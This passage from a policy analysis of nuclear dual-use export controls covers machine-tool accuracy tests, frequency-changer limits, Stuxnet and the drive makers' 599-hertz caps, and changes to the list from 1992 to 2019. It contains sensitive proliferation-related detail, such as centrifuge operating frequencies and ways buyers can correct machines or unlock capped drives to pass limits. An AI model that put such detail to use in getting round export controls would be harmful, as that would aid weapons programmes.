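The band seems wide enough for normal progress. A manufacturer would have to cut the error by a quarter to go from 8 micrometres to 6 within 18 months, and a model that became 10% more accurate each year would reach only about 6.9 micrometres by the next check. But a model with a stated accuracy of 8.1 micrometres has no reaffirmation date, so improvements in later versions could go unnoticed.

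Few parts of the dual-use list have a timetable of this kind. Manufacturers must confirm every 18 months that their machines are still less accurate than the 6-micrometre limit, but the members have no similar duty to check whether the limit itself is still right.

### Accuracy or repeatability

A more basic objection to positioning accuracy is that a buyer can improve it. If a slide always stops 8 micrometres too far to the right at a given point, a technician can enter a correction in the control unit that shifts the target 8 micrometres to the left. But a technician cannot correct scatter, the error that changes from one run to the next, without rebuilding the machine.

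The Wassenaar Arrangement's list of industrial goods has its own entry for machine tools. Until the end of 2014 that entry also used positioning accuracy, with a limit of 3.0 micrometres for lathes in the 2006 edition. Members then replaced it with "unidirectional positioning repeatability", which depends only on scatter. For each target position and direction of approach, the tester multiplies the standard deviation by four. The largest result in each direction is the repeatability in that direction, and the smaller of the two values is compared with the limit. For lathes the limit is now 0.9 micrometres on axes with less than a metre of travel and 1.1 on longer ones.

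The next table compares the measures for two machines. The first is the example from the ISO test. The second is invented and has large but very consistent errors; the table shows it before and after its buyer corrects them. All figures are in micrometres, and each machine has the same scatter at every target.

| Machine | Spread of average deviations | Standard deviation | Accuracy, 1988 edition | Accuracy, editions since 1997 | Repeatability |
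|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 3.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Second machine, as sold | 12.0 | 0.2 | 13.2 | 12.8 | 0.8 |
| Second machine, corrected | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

As sold, the second machine scores twice as badly as the first on the NSG's measure and falls well outside the NSG's reporting band. An afternoon's work with a laser makes it three times as good. Wassenaar's measure gives 0.8 before and after that work, which puts the machine on the list from the start.

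The NSG text partly deals with this problem by setting the limits "with all compensations available", so a manufacturer cannot switch off a correction it offers and quote the worse figure. But the test conditions refer to the compensation that the manufacturer will export with the machine, and a buyer can draw up a new correction table after delivery. To do this, the buyer needs a laser interferometer, which measures distance by counting wavelengths of light. The NSG controls some laser measuring systems, but since 1992 it has exempted most of those that measure the slide errors of machine tools. The exemption is sensible because factories everywhere need these instruments for routine maintenance, but it also makes it easy for buyers to correct their machines.

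A machine with good repeatability stops in the same place every time, but it can still cut poor parts if its slides are not square to each other or its frame bends under load. Positioning accuracy also misses most of these errors, because the tester moves one axis at a time and cuts no metal. Neither figure directly measures the parts a workshop can make. Repeatability is at least a property that the manufacturer builds in and the buyer cannot easily change, which is what a control parameter for machine tools should capture.

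According to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the European Union's control list draws on both the NSG text of July 2024 and the Wassenaar list of December 2024. A European manufacturer may therefore need both an accuracy figure and a repeatability figure for the same axis, calculated under editions of one standard published 26 years apart.

### From the control unit to the software

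In 1992 the electronics that guided a machine tool were a distinct and expensive product, and the NSG listed them separately. A numerical control unit needed a licence if it could coordinate more than four axes. A unit that could coordinate two to four axes also needed one if it could use measurements to change the tool's path during cutting, read computer-aided design files directly, or accept extra circuit boards that would take it past four axes, even if the boards were not installed. The entry also covered motion control boards, which let a computer drive a machine tool.

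Ordinary computers soon became fast enough to do this work. A limit on control units was then no longer effective, since a buyer could get an uncontrolled computer in one place and the program in another. The 1992 drafters had partly foreseen this and included a clause covering software that gave other electronic devices the numerical control capability of listed equipment.

By 2019 that clause had in effect become the main control. The list no longer has a hardware entry for control units. It covers software that enables "any combination of electronic devices" to act as a numerical control unit that can contour on five or more axes at once. The software needs a licence whether the exporter sends it separately or inside a control unit, so a finished five-axis unit is still controlled because of the program in it. The text no longer includes the three extra abilities. Measuring a part in the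 machine and reading design files are now routine, and a rule based on them would cover a large share of the controllers on sale.

The new rule depends less on hardware, but it controls software, which is much easier to copy. It also has large exemptions. Software that a manufacturer has specially designed or modified for an unlisted machine is exempt. So is software on general retail sale that users can install without much help, and software "in the public domain", which the list defines as available without restrictions on further distribution, other than copyright restrictions. LinuxCNC, a free program that grew out of a controller written at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can coordinate up to nine axes, and anyone can download it.

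This makes it hard to argue that the software in this entry is controllable in the NSG's sense. The entry still affects buyers who want a commercial controller with the manufacturer's support, because free software needs an engineer who can configure it for a particular machine. But a state weapons programme is likely to have such an engineer. A licence can still restrict the machine itself, whose stiff frame, precise screws and good bearings are harder to copy than a program.

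### Who sells accurate machines

Production of five-axis machines has spread far beyond the companies that made them in 1992. When the US Commerce Department assessed the market in 2009, it found makers in China and Taiwan, neither of which belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Taiwan is also outside the NSG, but China is a member and has undertaken to apply the same list as Germany or Japan. China has been the world's largest producer of machine tools for more than a decade.

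Leading German and Japanese manufacturers also sell five-axis machining centres with quoted positioning accuracies of about 5 micrometres, close to the NSG limit of 6. Most of these figures come from later editions of the standard or from other national methods, and the same machine may be at 6 micrometres or worse under the 1988 formula. Some catalogues give a plus-or-minus value, and "±5 micrometres" describes a band 10 micrometres wide, well outside the limit. With these corrections, good commercial machines seem to lie on both sides of the limit. In the terms of the lifetime model, C has roughly reached L for the better ordinary machines but not for those in the average workshop.

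Manufacturers have a reasonable case for relaxing the entry. A customer who makes car moulds and needs a five-axis machine in three months may not wait for a licence if another supplier can ship at once. The sale then goes to a company whose government checks exports less strictly, and the original supplier loses the income and does not know where the machine is.

The argument depends on the rival machine being a real substitute, and a five-axis machine's listing in a Chinese or Taiwanese catalogue does not show that it is. A weapons programme needs a machine that holds its accuracy for years, along with spare parts and service. Many Chinese manufacturers have bought the controllers for their better machines from Germany and Japan, which gives those two governments some influence over machines built elsewhere. Several German and Japanese manufacturers also fit sensors that lock a machine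 if somebody moves it and keep it locked until the manufacturer approves the new location. A programme that has to buy from a less capable source also loses time.

Iraq's purchases from Matrix Churchill are a reason to keep some control, but a poor guide to where the limit should be. The sales went ahead with licences, so a different accuracy limit would not have stopped them.

The case for change is strongest for the tests based on the number of axes. They cover small five-axis machines of modest accuracy, which many ordinary workshops now use and which would make a weapons programme's work more convenient rather than much more precise. Members could control such machines only if they also meet an accuracy or repeatability limit, as they have already done in effect for long milling machines. The 6- and 4-micrometre limits are easier to justify, because fairly few suppliers still make machines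 much more accurate than these limits require. For these limits, fixing the measurement is more urgent. Members could either adopt a current edition of the standard and recalculate the numbers, or switch to measuring repeatability.

Governments can also set different limits for different destinations. A schedule in British sanctions law, for example, sets a 30-micrometre limit for one destination, which covers many ordinary machines that could go elsewhere without a licence. A limit this wide would overwhelm a licensing office if it applied to all trade, but it is manageable for a country to which the government wants to allow few sales.

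## Noticing that ordinary motor drives have reached the limit

It is debatable whether ordinary machine tools have reached their limit, but manufacturers have more or less shown that ordinary frequency changers, the devices that set the speed of electric motors, have reached theirs. The manufacturers' standard products could exceed the dual-use list's 600-hertz limit, and from 2012 onwards several companies restricted those products to stay just below it.

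### From mains current to a spinning rotor

Mains electricity alternates 50 or 60 times a second, and an ordinary AC motor turns at a speed that follows this frequency. A frequency changer, usually called a drive in industry, converts the mains supply into direct current. Fast electronic switches then cut the direct current into pulses that imitate an alternating supply at the frequency the user chooses. At 50 hertz the simplest type of motor turns at up to 3,000 revolutions a minute, and at 600 hertz it could reach 36,000. Most drives run motors far below that speed, in pumps, fans and conveyors, where a factory saves electricity by slowing the motor when it doesn't need full output.

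A gas centrifuge needs a much higher frequency because it separates uranium better the faster its rotor wall moves, and a narrow rotor has to spin very fast to reach a high wall speed. The IR-1, the first model that Iran installed in large numbers, has a rotor about 10 centimetres across. On 50-hertz current, its wall would move at 16 metres a second. At the machine's nominal frequency of 1,064 hertz, the wall moves at about 334 metres a second, close to the speed of sound in air. The frequency also has to stay steady, because the motor turns in step with it and vibration can destroy a rotor at certain speeds.

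### The entry of 1992

The IAEA text of 1992 covers a frequency changer only if it meets four tests. The changer must supply at least 40 watts through a multiphase output, which carries several currents that peak in turn to make the motor's magnetic field rotate. It must be able to operate between 600 and 2,000 hertz and hold its frequency to better than 0.1%. Its total harmonic distortion, a measure of how far the output departs from a smooth wave, must be below 10%.

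The drafters seem to have taken these values from the centrifuge. The entry excludes frequency changers built specially for centrifuge motors, which belong on the trigger list, but it describes those motors as running in a vacuum at 600 to 2,000 hertz and drawing 50 to 1,000 volt-amperes each (a volt-ampere is at most a watt of useful power). The control uses the same frequency range, and its 40 watts is a little below what the smallest motor draws. Readers can learn much less about what a weapons programme needs from the round imperial figures elsewhere on the list.

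Two of the four tests, power and frequency stability, did little to separate ordinary drives from drives suited to centrifuges. According to *Dual-use regulation*, a guidance page from the German manufacturer Lenze, the licence-free version of one of the company's standard ranges starts at 0.37 kilowatts, nine times the power limit. Any drive that takes its timing from a quartz crystal keeps its frequency well within 0.1%. The entry therefore depended on the other two tests, frequency and distortion.

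### How ordinary drives passed 600 hertz

According to iTeh Standards' *Adjustable speed electrical power drive systems* (1998), the European standard for general-purpose drives applied to outputs of up to 600 hertz. The match with the control list may be a coincidence, but it suggests that engineers in the late 1990s considered 600 hertz the upper limit of ordinary use.

By then some drives already produced higher frequencies. A drive needs roughly ten or more pulses to approximate one cycle acceptably, so its highest useful output frequency is about a tenth of its switching rate. The power transistors common in the 1980s switched one or two thousand times a second. A newer type that spread in the 1990s could switch 16,000 times a second, which allows an output of about 1,600 hertz. Manufacturers wanted the faster switches mainly because they made motors quieter and smoother, but the switches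 also raised the output frequency a drive could reach, whether or not the customer needed it.

Danfoss, a Danish company, gave a maximum output frequency of 1,000 hertz in its manuals for VLT 5000 drives in the late 1990s, and Siemens gave 650 hertz for its Micromaster 440 in the 2000s. A Lenze manual for a later model, the i700, mentions a maximum of 1,999 hertz before the company reduced it. According to the same manual, the drive's output is limited to the lower of two values, one that depends on the switching frequency and one that is fixed for the device. Once the switches were fast enough, the fixed maximum was simply a number the manufacturer chose.

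Some customers did need these frequencies, but only in specialised markets. Control Techniques (2015), in *Drive Users may be Breaking The Law*, listed grinding, car testing and turbine test benches among the uses, and the trade journalist Pye (2015), in *EU targets high frequency drives*, added some medical diagnostic equipment. In the lifetime model, C, the performance of ordinary products, had passed the frequency limit although most buyers had not asked for such high frequencies.

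A drive that could reach 1,000 hertz did not automatically need a licence, because its distortion also had to be below a set limit. Drives make their output from pulses, so the voltage is very uneven. Even the simplest stepped waveform, with six steps to a cycle, has a distortion of about 31%, three times the limit. On that measure, an ordinary drive without an output filter fell outside the entry.

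But the entry didn't specify whether officials should measure the voltage or the current. A motor's windings smooth the current, so with a suitable motor attached, the same drive could fail the test on voltage and pass it on current. The list includes a test standard for machine tools, but for frequency changers it left the exporter and the licensing officer to pick the measurement that decided the case.

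### Iran's drives and Stuxnet

The best public evidence that such drives mattered comes from Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 that attacked them. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, an analysis of its code by Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security company Symantec, reports that the program searched for Siemens industrial controllers connected to at least 33 drives from either of two makers, Vacon in Finland and Fararo Paya in Tehran. It acted only if the drives had been running between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It then raised their output to 1,410 hertz for a short time, and some weeks later cut it to 2 hertz before returning it to 1,064.

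Albright, Brannan and Walrond of the Institute for Science and International Security pointed out in December 2010 that the IR-1 centrifuge had a nominal frequency of 1,064 hertz. Iran had removed about 1,000 IR-1s from its enrichment plant at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010, and they thought Stuxnet was a plausible cause. All the running frequencies in Stuxnet's code fall within the 1992 entry's range of 600 to 2,000 hertz, so the drafters had chosen the right range.

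The code shows what the attackers believed was in the plant. This is strong evidence of what was there, because the attack would have failed if they had been badly wrong. It doesn't show how the Finnish drives reached Iran, or whether anyone exported them illegally. The Iranian maker's presence is less encouraging for export control, because it suggests that by about 2009 Iran could get at least some of its drives at home. A domestic maker may still depend on imported transistors and circuit boards, however.

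In 2007 Gholamreza Aghazadeh, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that about 50 centrifuges had exploded the year before because somebody had tampered with imported power-supply equipment. He may have been describing backup power supplies rather than frequency changers, but the incident still shows how much a centrifuge plant depends on the quality of its electricity and on whoever sold the equipment.

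Stuxnet also raises the question of whether the distortion test made the 1992 entry too narrow. If the Vacon drives at Natanz were ordinary industrial models without special filters, the entry may not have covered them, even though they were turning uranium centrifuges. Without the distortion test, though, the entry's frequency limit would have covered drives that mostly ran pumps.

### The changes of 2012

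The group's members rewrote the entry at their June 2012 plenary in Seattle, during the long review of both lists. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Czech Republic* (2013) shows the old and new wording side by side.

| Test | Before June 2012 | Since June 2012 | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of device | Any frequency changer or generator | Only those usable to drive a motor | Narrower |
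| Multiphase output | 40 watts or more | 40 volt-amperes or more | Slightly wider |
| Frequency | Capable of operating between 600 and 2,000 Hz | Operating at 600 Hz or more | Wider at the top |
| Harmonic distortion | Below 10% | No test | Much wider |
| Frequency control | Better than 0.1% | Better than 0.2% | Slightly wider |
| Software | None listed for these devices | Software for using them or releasing their performance | New control |

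The comparison gives no reasons for these changes, and neither does the passage on frequency changers in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Understandings Reached* (2014), the American rule that put them into effect in August 2014. A new note names products that may meet the tests, including "variable speed drives", "AC power supplies" and electronic test equipment. Negotiators probably added these trade names because exporters had been selling such products without realising that they might be on the list. The revision came less than two years after the published analysis of Stuxnet, which may also have influenced it, although no public document links the two.

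Removing the distortion test had the largest effect. Before that, a product had to meet four limits to be listed, and many ordinary drives arguably failed one of them. Afterward, nearly any drive that could reach 600 hertz qualified. Pye called the change apparently minor but noted that it brought a much wider range of products under control.

Members therefore controlled more ordinary drives, knowingly or not, in order to cover drives of concern that the old limits had missed. This was reasonable, because a drive with a rough waveform can still turn a centrifuge. They could have raised the frequency limit at the same time to spare ordinary drives, but 600 hertz was the bottom of the range they associated with centrifuge motors, and a higher limit would have released some drives that a programme could use.

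The 600-hertz limit is very probably still in force. The 2019 IAEA text has the same values as the 2012 revision, and the changes the group published for 2023 and 2025 do not affect this entry.

### Stopping at 599 hertz

The European Union applied the new entry from December 2014. People in the industry commonly say that manufacturers such as Danfoss responded by capping their standard drives just below 600 hertz, and the manufacturers' own documents support this. Danfoss says in a guide that newer software holds the output to 590 hertz "due to export control regulations". Lenze gives the same reason for the 599 hertz cap it introduced across several ranges between 2015 and 2017. KEB, another German maker, treats drives that its software holds to 599 hertz as exempt from authorisation. According to Pye, Kollmorgen made its change in products it shipped after 31 December 2014.

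Control Techniques, a British company then owned by Emerson, acted earlier. It launched its Unidrive M range in 2012 with a maximum of 550 hertz and later revised older models to the same figure, describing this as preparation for the new law. In one manual, ABB lists a range of up to 598 hertz and asks customers who need more to contact the company. ABB gives no reason for the limit there, but an engineer would be unlikely to choose 598 on technical grounds.

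The manufacturers kept serving the high-frequency market. Control Techniques developed a separate range for it, and Lenze continued to supply versions of the i700 with the old maximum for certain applications. Only a small minority of the products now need a licence. A buyer who wants 1,000 hertz has to ask for a special model and explain what it is for. Before the caps, the same buyer could have ordered an ordinary drive without standing out from customers who wanted one to run a pump.

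Machine builders had more trouble than drive makers. A grinding machine may contain a high-frequency drive, and Control Techniques warned that the exporter of the machine, not the maker of the drive, was responsible for checking whether it needed a licence. Pye found that people in the industry disagreed about whether the rule covered drives inside other products.

Under the NSG text, a drive designed for a particular machine or vehicle is controlled only if it would still meet the limits once removed. Even then, the list's general notes require a licence for the machine because of the drive only if the drive is a principal element of the machine and can feasibly be removed. Governments judge whether it is a principal element by quantity, value and the know-how involved. One drive in a large grinding machine would probably not make the machine require a licence, but an expensive drive in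 a cheap cabinet might.

### Controlling the key

The list could classify a capped drive by what its hardware could do or by what the product does as sold. The maraging steel entry goes by potential, since it also covers soft steel that a buyer could harden. Before 2012, the frequency-changer entry had similar wording, "capable of operating". Members removed that phrase and added a note under which each government decides whether a particular device meets the limits, "taking into account hardware and software constraints".

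This note makes a cap worthwhile. Two drives with identical transistors can fall on different sides of the limit because software keeps one of them below 600 hertz. Kollmorgen kept the same model numbers when it changed its software, so a customs officer comparing a drive with a catalogue would also need to know the software version to tell which kind it was.

Governments also have to decide how firm a cap must be. The note sets no standard, so two members could reach different conclusions about the same product. KEB's guidance suggests one workable test. In its exempt drives, users cannot change the maximum, and the drive stops powering the motor if the frequency goes above 599 hertz. If the software allows a drive to keep running above 600 hertz, KEB treats it as needing authorisation. Danfoss and Lenze have also restricted which software versions a customer can install.

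The 2012 changes also covered ways of removing a cap. One new entry covers software, encryption keys and codes "specially designed to enhance or release" an unlisted drive's performance so that it meets the limits. A company can export a drive capped at 599 hertz without a licence under these controls, but it needs one to send the buyer a key that raises the maximum to 1,000 hertz. Another new entry covers software that improves a drive already on the list. Members also extended a third entry to software specially designed for using listed frequency changers.

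The list controls steel that the buyer could improve, but for drives that could be improved, it controls only the means of improving them, such as software keys. This leaves much ordinary trade unrestricted, but a key is much harder to detect at a border than a pallet of steel. The approach works only as long as manufacturers keep their keys to themselves, because the list's general exemption for software in the public domain applies here too.

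In the same review, members added controls almost identical to those for drives on software and keys for the high-speed cameras used to film explosive tests. Manufacturers of digital products now normally sold one piece of hardware at several levels of performance, which the drafters of 1992 had little reason to expect.

Members had to change the rules for maintenance too. In 2019 they exempted the minimum software a licensed buyer needs to install, operate, maintain or repair an item. They also exempted corrections of defects, provided the new version does not otherwise improve what the item can do. A manufacturer can therefore send a licensed customer a fix for an overheating fault without a second application, but not if the fix also raises the maximum frequency.

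### Reading the signs

An official who wants to know whether a limit is out of date would probably look first at licence applications. If ordinary products have reached the limit, applications should rise while refusals stay low. Suppose an office receives 100 applications a year for frequency changers and refuses five of them. Ordinary drives then pass 600 hertz, applications rise to 1,000, and the office still refuses five. The refusal rate has fallen from 5% to 0.5%, but the control stops as many sales as before. The office now examines 200 applications for each refusal, up from 20.

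A rising approval rate is therefore good evidence of over-inclusion but poor evidence that the control has stopped doing anything useful. The rate can also rise because suspicious buyers expect a refusal and don't apply, or because officials approve sales that they should stop, as they did with Matrix Churchill's machine tools. To learn whether they could safely relax the limit, officials would need to compare the performance of the goods they refuse with that of the goods they approve. If every refused drive ran far above 600 hertz, a higher limit might let through few of the drives they now refuse. But buyers who know the new limit may start asking for drives just below it, which the comparison would not show.

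The number of licence applications becomes less useful once manufacturers cap their standard drives at 599 hertz. Those drives no longer need applications because of their frequency, and the licensing office may see only a modest number from specialised customers. From its own files, the office could conclude that ordinary products had never reached the limit. It would have to read the manufacturers' catalogues to learn that half the industry's drives stop within 50 hertz of the same frequency.

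Clustering just below a limit is the clearest sign that ordinary commercial products have reached it. It shows that manufacturers could make better products but would rather give up some performance than need a licence. Whether the control has failed depends on what a buyer can do with a product just below the limit. For machine tools it may have failed, because a lathe that just escapes control cuts practically as well as one that is just covered.

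The drives are better evidence in favour of the control. An IR-1 powered at 599 hertz would turn at 56% of its nominal speed. In theory, a centrifuge's maximum output rises with the fourth power of its wall speed, which would leave about a tenth of normal output. In real machines, output rises with something closer to the square, which would leave about a third. A programme could respond by building more centrifuges or changing their design, but either would take time. So the caps removed a useful capability from the most widely available drives, with almost no effect on the people who normally buy them. By this sign the limit worked, and it probably worked better after 2014 than when manufacturers were selling 1,000-hertz drives as standard.

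The conditions for this success were unusual. Few customers wanted the extra frequency, and manufacturers could withhold it by changing software. A toolmaker could not withhold accuracy, because its customers are paying for it, and a carbon fibre producer cannot limit stiffness with a software setting. A cap also would not help if the product just below the limit were nearly as dangerous as the one above it. An AI model trained with slightly less computation than the threshold poses this problem.

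Performance set by software is a more worrying sign, because it means that ordinary hardware has already passed the limit and the control depends on a restriction the manufacturer has added. When hardware improves, products pass a limit one model at a time, and officials have some years to notice. If a manufacturer's restriction failed, every drive that relied on it could become more capable at once, including those already abroad, with no new shipment to inspect. The licence requirement for keys reduces this risk but cannot remove it.

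The commercial case for capping drives at 600 hertz could also weaken. If high-speed compressors or spindles became common enough that ordinary customers wanted more than 600 hertz, manufacturers would start to lose sales by capping their drives. They would then have to apply for many more licences or press governments to raise the limit. The share of drives sold in high-frequency versions, which manufacturers already know, would give earlier warning of this than the number of refusals.

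## Checking the list entry by entry: what has changed since 1992

Frequency changers are only one of the 65 entries on the 1992 dual-use list. If commercial progress eroded the rest of the list in the same way, later versions should contain many relaxed limits and deleted entries. The IAEA texts of 1992 and October 2019 differ in many places, but few of the differences are relaxed limits or deleted entries.

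By 2019 members had added eight entries and dropped only three, bringing the list to 70 entries for equipment and materials. Well over half of the 1992 entries still had essentially the same figures. Where members had changed a number, the entry usually covered more products than before.

### Fifteen entries compared

These 15 entries come from different parts of the list, and their figures or wording are easy to compare. They do not include machine tools, frequency changers or carbon fibre.

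| Entry | 1992 | 2019 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isostatic presses | 69 MPa or more; chamber over 152 mm | Same | Same |
| Vibration test systems | 50 kN or more; 10 g between 20 and 2,000 Hz | Same, with separate parts added | Slightly wider |
| High-strength aluminium | 460 MPa or more; over 75 mm across | Same | Nearly the same |
| High-speed pulse generators | Over 6 V; transitions under 500 picoseconds | Same | Nearly the same |
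| Enriched boron | Over 20% boron-10 by weight | Anything above the natural share, about 18.5% | Wider |
| Maraging steel | 2,050 MPa or more | 1,950 MPa or more | Wider |
| Copper vapour lasers | 40 W or more | 30 W or more | Wider |
| High-velocity guns | 2 km/s or more | 1.5 km/s or more | Wider |
| Filament winding machines | Rotors 75–400 mm across, 600 mm or longer | Tubes 75–650 mm across, 300 mm or longer | Wider |
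| Hydrogen distillation columns | 1 m or more across, 5 m or longer | 30 cm or more across, 4 m or longer | Wider |
| Neutron generators | Tritium–deuterium type | Also deuterium–deuterium, from 3 billion neutrons a second | Wider |
| Coordinate measuring machines | (1.25 + L/1000) µm along one axis | Same for two axes; (1.7 + L/800) µm in any direction for three or more | Recast |
| Oscilloscopes | 1 GHz, or over 1 billion samples a second | No entry | Removed |
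| Rhenium | No entry | Hollow cylinders 100–300 mm inside, over 20 kg | New |
| Tritium production targets | No entry | Targets containing enriched lithium-6 | New |

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has revised the list several times since 2019. Only one of the changes it explained in July 2023 affects this table. Members lowered the pressure range for hydrogen distillation columns from 0.5–5 megapascals to 0.1–1 megapascals to account for new ways of producing heavy water.

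### Limits that stayed the same

For some of the entries whose limits have not changed, ordinary industrial products already exceeded the limit in 1992. Manufacturers use hot isostatic presses to close tiny pores in metal castings, typically at around 100 megapascals, and they did so long before the list existed. The 69-megapascal limit therefore covered most industrial hot isostatic presses from the start and mainly excluded small or low-pressure ones. It has probably lasted because the presses are expensive and few companies make them, so sales are few enough for a licensing office to handle.

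The aluminium limit was also below the strength of alloys in ordinary use. The aircraft alloy 7075, which dates from the 1940s, reaches about 570 megapascals, well above the limit of 460. The entry remains manageable because it covers only tubes and solid pieces more than 75 millimetres across. In 2001 Iraq tried to import tubes of this alloy that were 81 millimetres across. The American government argued that they were for centrifuges, but in 2003 IAEA inspectors reported finding no evidence that Iraq wanted them for anything except rockets. The entry covered the tubes whichever use Iraq intended, so the licensing decision depended on judging the buyer.

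Pulse generators are a better test of whether a limit stays useful as commercial technology advances, because electronics have improved so much. The list covers a generator only if it switches in less than 500 picoseconds and delivers more than 6 volts into a load of less than 55 ohms. Ordinary logic chips now switch far faster than the first condition requires, but at around one volt, and faster chips don't make the second condition much easier to meet. That second condition has kept the entry from covering ordinary electronics.

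Members kept the numerical limits for vibration systems, which shake equipment to test whether it will survive transport or flight, and added the systems' main parts to the entry. The 2019 text covers shaker units that can deliver 50 kilonewtons and some digital control units, so a buyer can no longer avoid the entry by ordering a system in pieces.

### Maraging steel and other tightened limits

The strength at which maraging steel needs a licence has fallen from 2,050 megapascals in 1992 to 1,950. Neither text explains the change, but it may reflect how steelmakers grade the alloy. They name each grade after its approximate strength in thousands of pounds per square inch. The 250 grade typically reaches about 1,800 megapascals and the 300 grade a little over 2,000. The 1992 limit was in the middle of the 300 grade's range, so a batch could be above or below it depending on composition and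 heat treatment. The newer limit is between the two grades, so it covers most 300-grade steel but not the 250 grade.

A centrifuge programme would have lost little speed by using steel just below the old limit. For a thin rotor of a given density, the highest safe wall speed rises with the square root of the material's strength, so steel at 1,950 megapascals allows about 97.5% as much speed as steel at 2,050. In the lifetime model, L was slightly above R, and members corrected the under-inclusion by lowering L.

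Members probably had similar reasons for tightening two other limits. They lowered the limit for copper vapour lasers, which are useful for separating uranium isotopes, from 40 watts to 30. Under the 1992 text, a programme could have bought four 30-watt lasers without a licence and had as much power as three 40-watt ones. Members also lowered the limit for high-velocity guns, which fire projectiles at samples to show how materials behave under shock, from 2 to 1.5 kilometres a second. They explicitly included guns driven by ordinary propellant but exempted guns specially designed for high-velocity weapon systems.

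### A new measure for measuring machines

A coordinate measuring machine measures a finished part's dimensions by touching it with a probe at many points. The 1992 entry covers a machine with two or more axes if its measurement uncertainty along a single axis is no more than (1.25 + L/1000) micrometres, where L is the measured length in millimetres. For a length of 400 millimetres, the limit is 1.65 micrometres.

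By 2019 members had kept this formula only for machines with two axes. For machines with three or more, the limit is (1.7 + L/800) micrometres, or 2.2 over 400 millimetres, and it applies to the largest error the manufacturer allows in any direction. A higher limit normally brings more machines under control, but the change of test offsets at least some of that effect. The same machine shows a larger error on the new test because a diagonal measurement combines the errors of several axes and also picks up any failure of the axes to be square to each other.

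Some machines therefore came off the list while others went onto it. For example, a machine with an error of 1.6 micrometres along its best axis over 400 millimetres and 2.5 in the worst direction would be listed under the old test but not the new one. A machine with an error of 1.8 along every axis and 2.1 in the worst direction would be listed only under the new test. The second machine is arguably more useful, because a workshop rarely measures along only one axis.

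Members also adopted a newer test standard when they made this change. The 1992 text cites a German guideline, and the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1998) keeps both the formula and the guideline. The 2019 text cites an international standard of 2009, so members must have made the change after that. They also specified that officials should use the manufacturer's figure for the machine's most accurate configuration, which prevents a seller from quoting a worse result obtained with a poorer probe. Members changed the test standard, the property measured and the limit together, which they had not done for machine tools.

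### Oscilloscopes

An oscilloscope plots an electrical signal against time. The 1992 list placed it under nuclear testing equipment because the signals from a test last a tiny fraction of a second and can be recorded only once, since the explosion soon destroys the nearest detectors.

The 1992 IAEA text set separate limits for analogue and digital instruments. It listed analogue instruments, which trace the signal on a screen with an electron beam, if their bandwidth was 1 gigahertz or more. Bandwidth is the range of frequencies an instrument can display without losing more than about 30% of the signal's height. The limit was 4 gigahertz for instruments that build up a picture of a repeating signal, which are less useful for an event that happens only once.

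A digital oscilloscope measures a signal at regular intervals and stores the readings. The entry covered models that could record a single event with readings less than a nanosecond apart (more than one billion samples a second), distinguish at least 256 voltage levels and store at least 256 readings. Ordinary digital models already met the last two conditions, so in practice whether an instrument needed a licence depended on its sampling rate.

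The American manufacturer Tektronix had sold an analogue oscilloscope with a 1-gigahertz bandwidth since about 1979, but it was an expensive laboratory instrument. Digital models improved much faster. In 1991 Hewlett-Packard introduced an inexpensive range that took 20 million samples a second, a fiftieth of the list's limit of one billion. By the mid-1990s, Tektronix was selling bench instruments that took several billion. Its TDS 210, introduced in 1997 at roughly $1,000, took exactly one billion, and the entry did not cover it because it applied only to instruments above the limit.

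Between the two inexpensive models, the sampling rate rose fiftyfold in six years, or about 92% a year. At that pace, a tenfold increase in the limit would have lasted only about three and a half years. But the pace soon slowed, and many entry-level oscilloscopes sold in the 2020s still take only one or two billion samples a second, so a limit of ten billion would have left them uncontrolled for decades.

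In notes dated 30 September 1997, less than five years after the dual-use rules took effect, thirty governments told the IAEA that they had removed oscilloscopes and transient recorders, which capture single events, from the list. The only reason they gave was "developments in nuclear-related technology". That could refer to changes in how weapons laboratories make measurements, but given the state of the market, commercial progress is the more likely explanation.

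A higher limit might also have controlled little that mattered. One generation of a bomb's chain reaction takes roughly ten nanoseconds, so an instrument at the old limit records about ten readings per generation. If that was good enough for a weapons programme, ordinary products had reached R, and no limit could have separated them from the instruments a weapons programme needed.

The United States nevertheless kept the 1992 limits as a national control, in entry 3A292 of its Commerce Control List, after the group had dropped them. An American manufacturer could therefore need a licence for an instrument that a competitor elsewhere could ship without one. Bandwidth had grown much more in the fastest oscilloscopes than in the cheapest, and the Wassenaar Arrangement later adopted an entry for real-time oscilloscopes that begins at 60 gigahertz, sixty times the NSG's old analogue limit.

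### Why members changed the entries

Members have not changed the limits in four of the 15 entries. Of the other 11, only the oscilloscope entry changed mainly because of commercial progress. The causes given for most of the others are inferred, since the group has published few reasons for changes made before 2019.

Members changed five entries to account for weapons-relevant techniques or materials that the 1992 list had missed. Filament winding machines make composite tubes, including centrifuge rotors. During their 2010–2013 review, members raised the maximum rotor diameter on the trigger list from 400 to 650 millimetres, which almost certainly explains why the winding entry has the same new maximum. Smaller distillation columns can still help produce heavy water. A buyer of a neutron generator that uses only deuterium does not need to obtain tritium, which the list controls separately.

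Rhenium is a rare, very dense metal used in jet engines. Its entry uses the same dimensions and weight as the tungsten entry, so a programme cannot avoid control by switching metals. It also covers mixtures of the two. The 1992 list did not cover a cylinder that was half tungsten and half rhenium, because its tungsten entry applied only to alloys with more than 90% tungsten.

Members added tritium target assemblies to the list after 1992, although the technique is old. A reactor makes tritium by irradiating lithium-6, and the 1992 list already covered both materials. The new entry covers the assemblies that hold the lithium-6 during irradiation. According to the IAEA text of 2019, the reason for the entry is that tritium is vital for boosted fission weapons, in which a small amount of fusion increases the yield.

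Two changes corrected wording or measurement. One introduced the new test for measuring machines, and the other revised the threshold for boron-10. Boron-10 makes up about 20% of the atoms in natural boron but only 18.5% of its weight, because it is the lighter isotope. The 1992 drafters seem to have confused the two figures when they set the threshold at "20% by weight". As a result, slightly enriched boron was not controlled until members replaced the figure with "greater than its natural isotopic abundance".

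The remaining three are maraging steel, copper vapour lasers and high-velocity guns, for which members seem to have decided that the original limits were slightly too loose.

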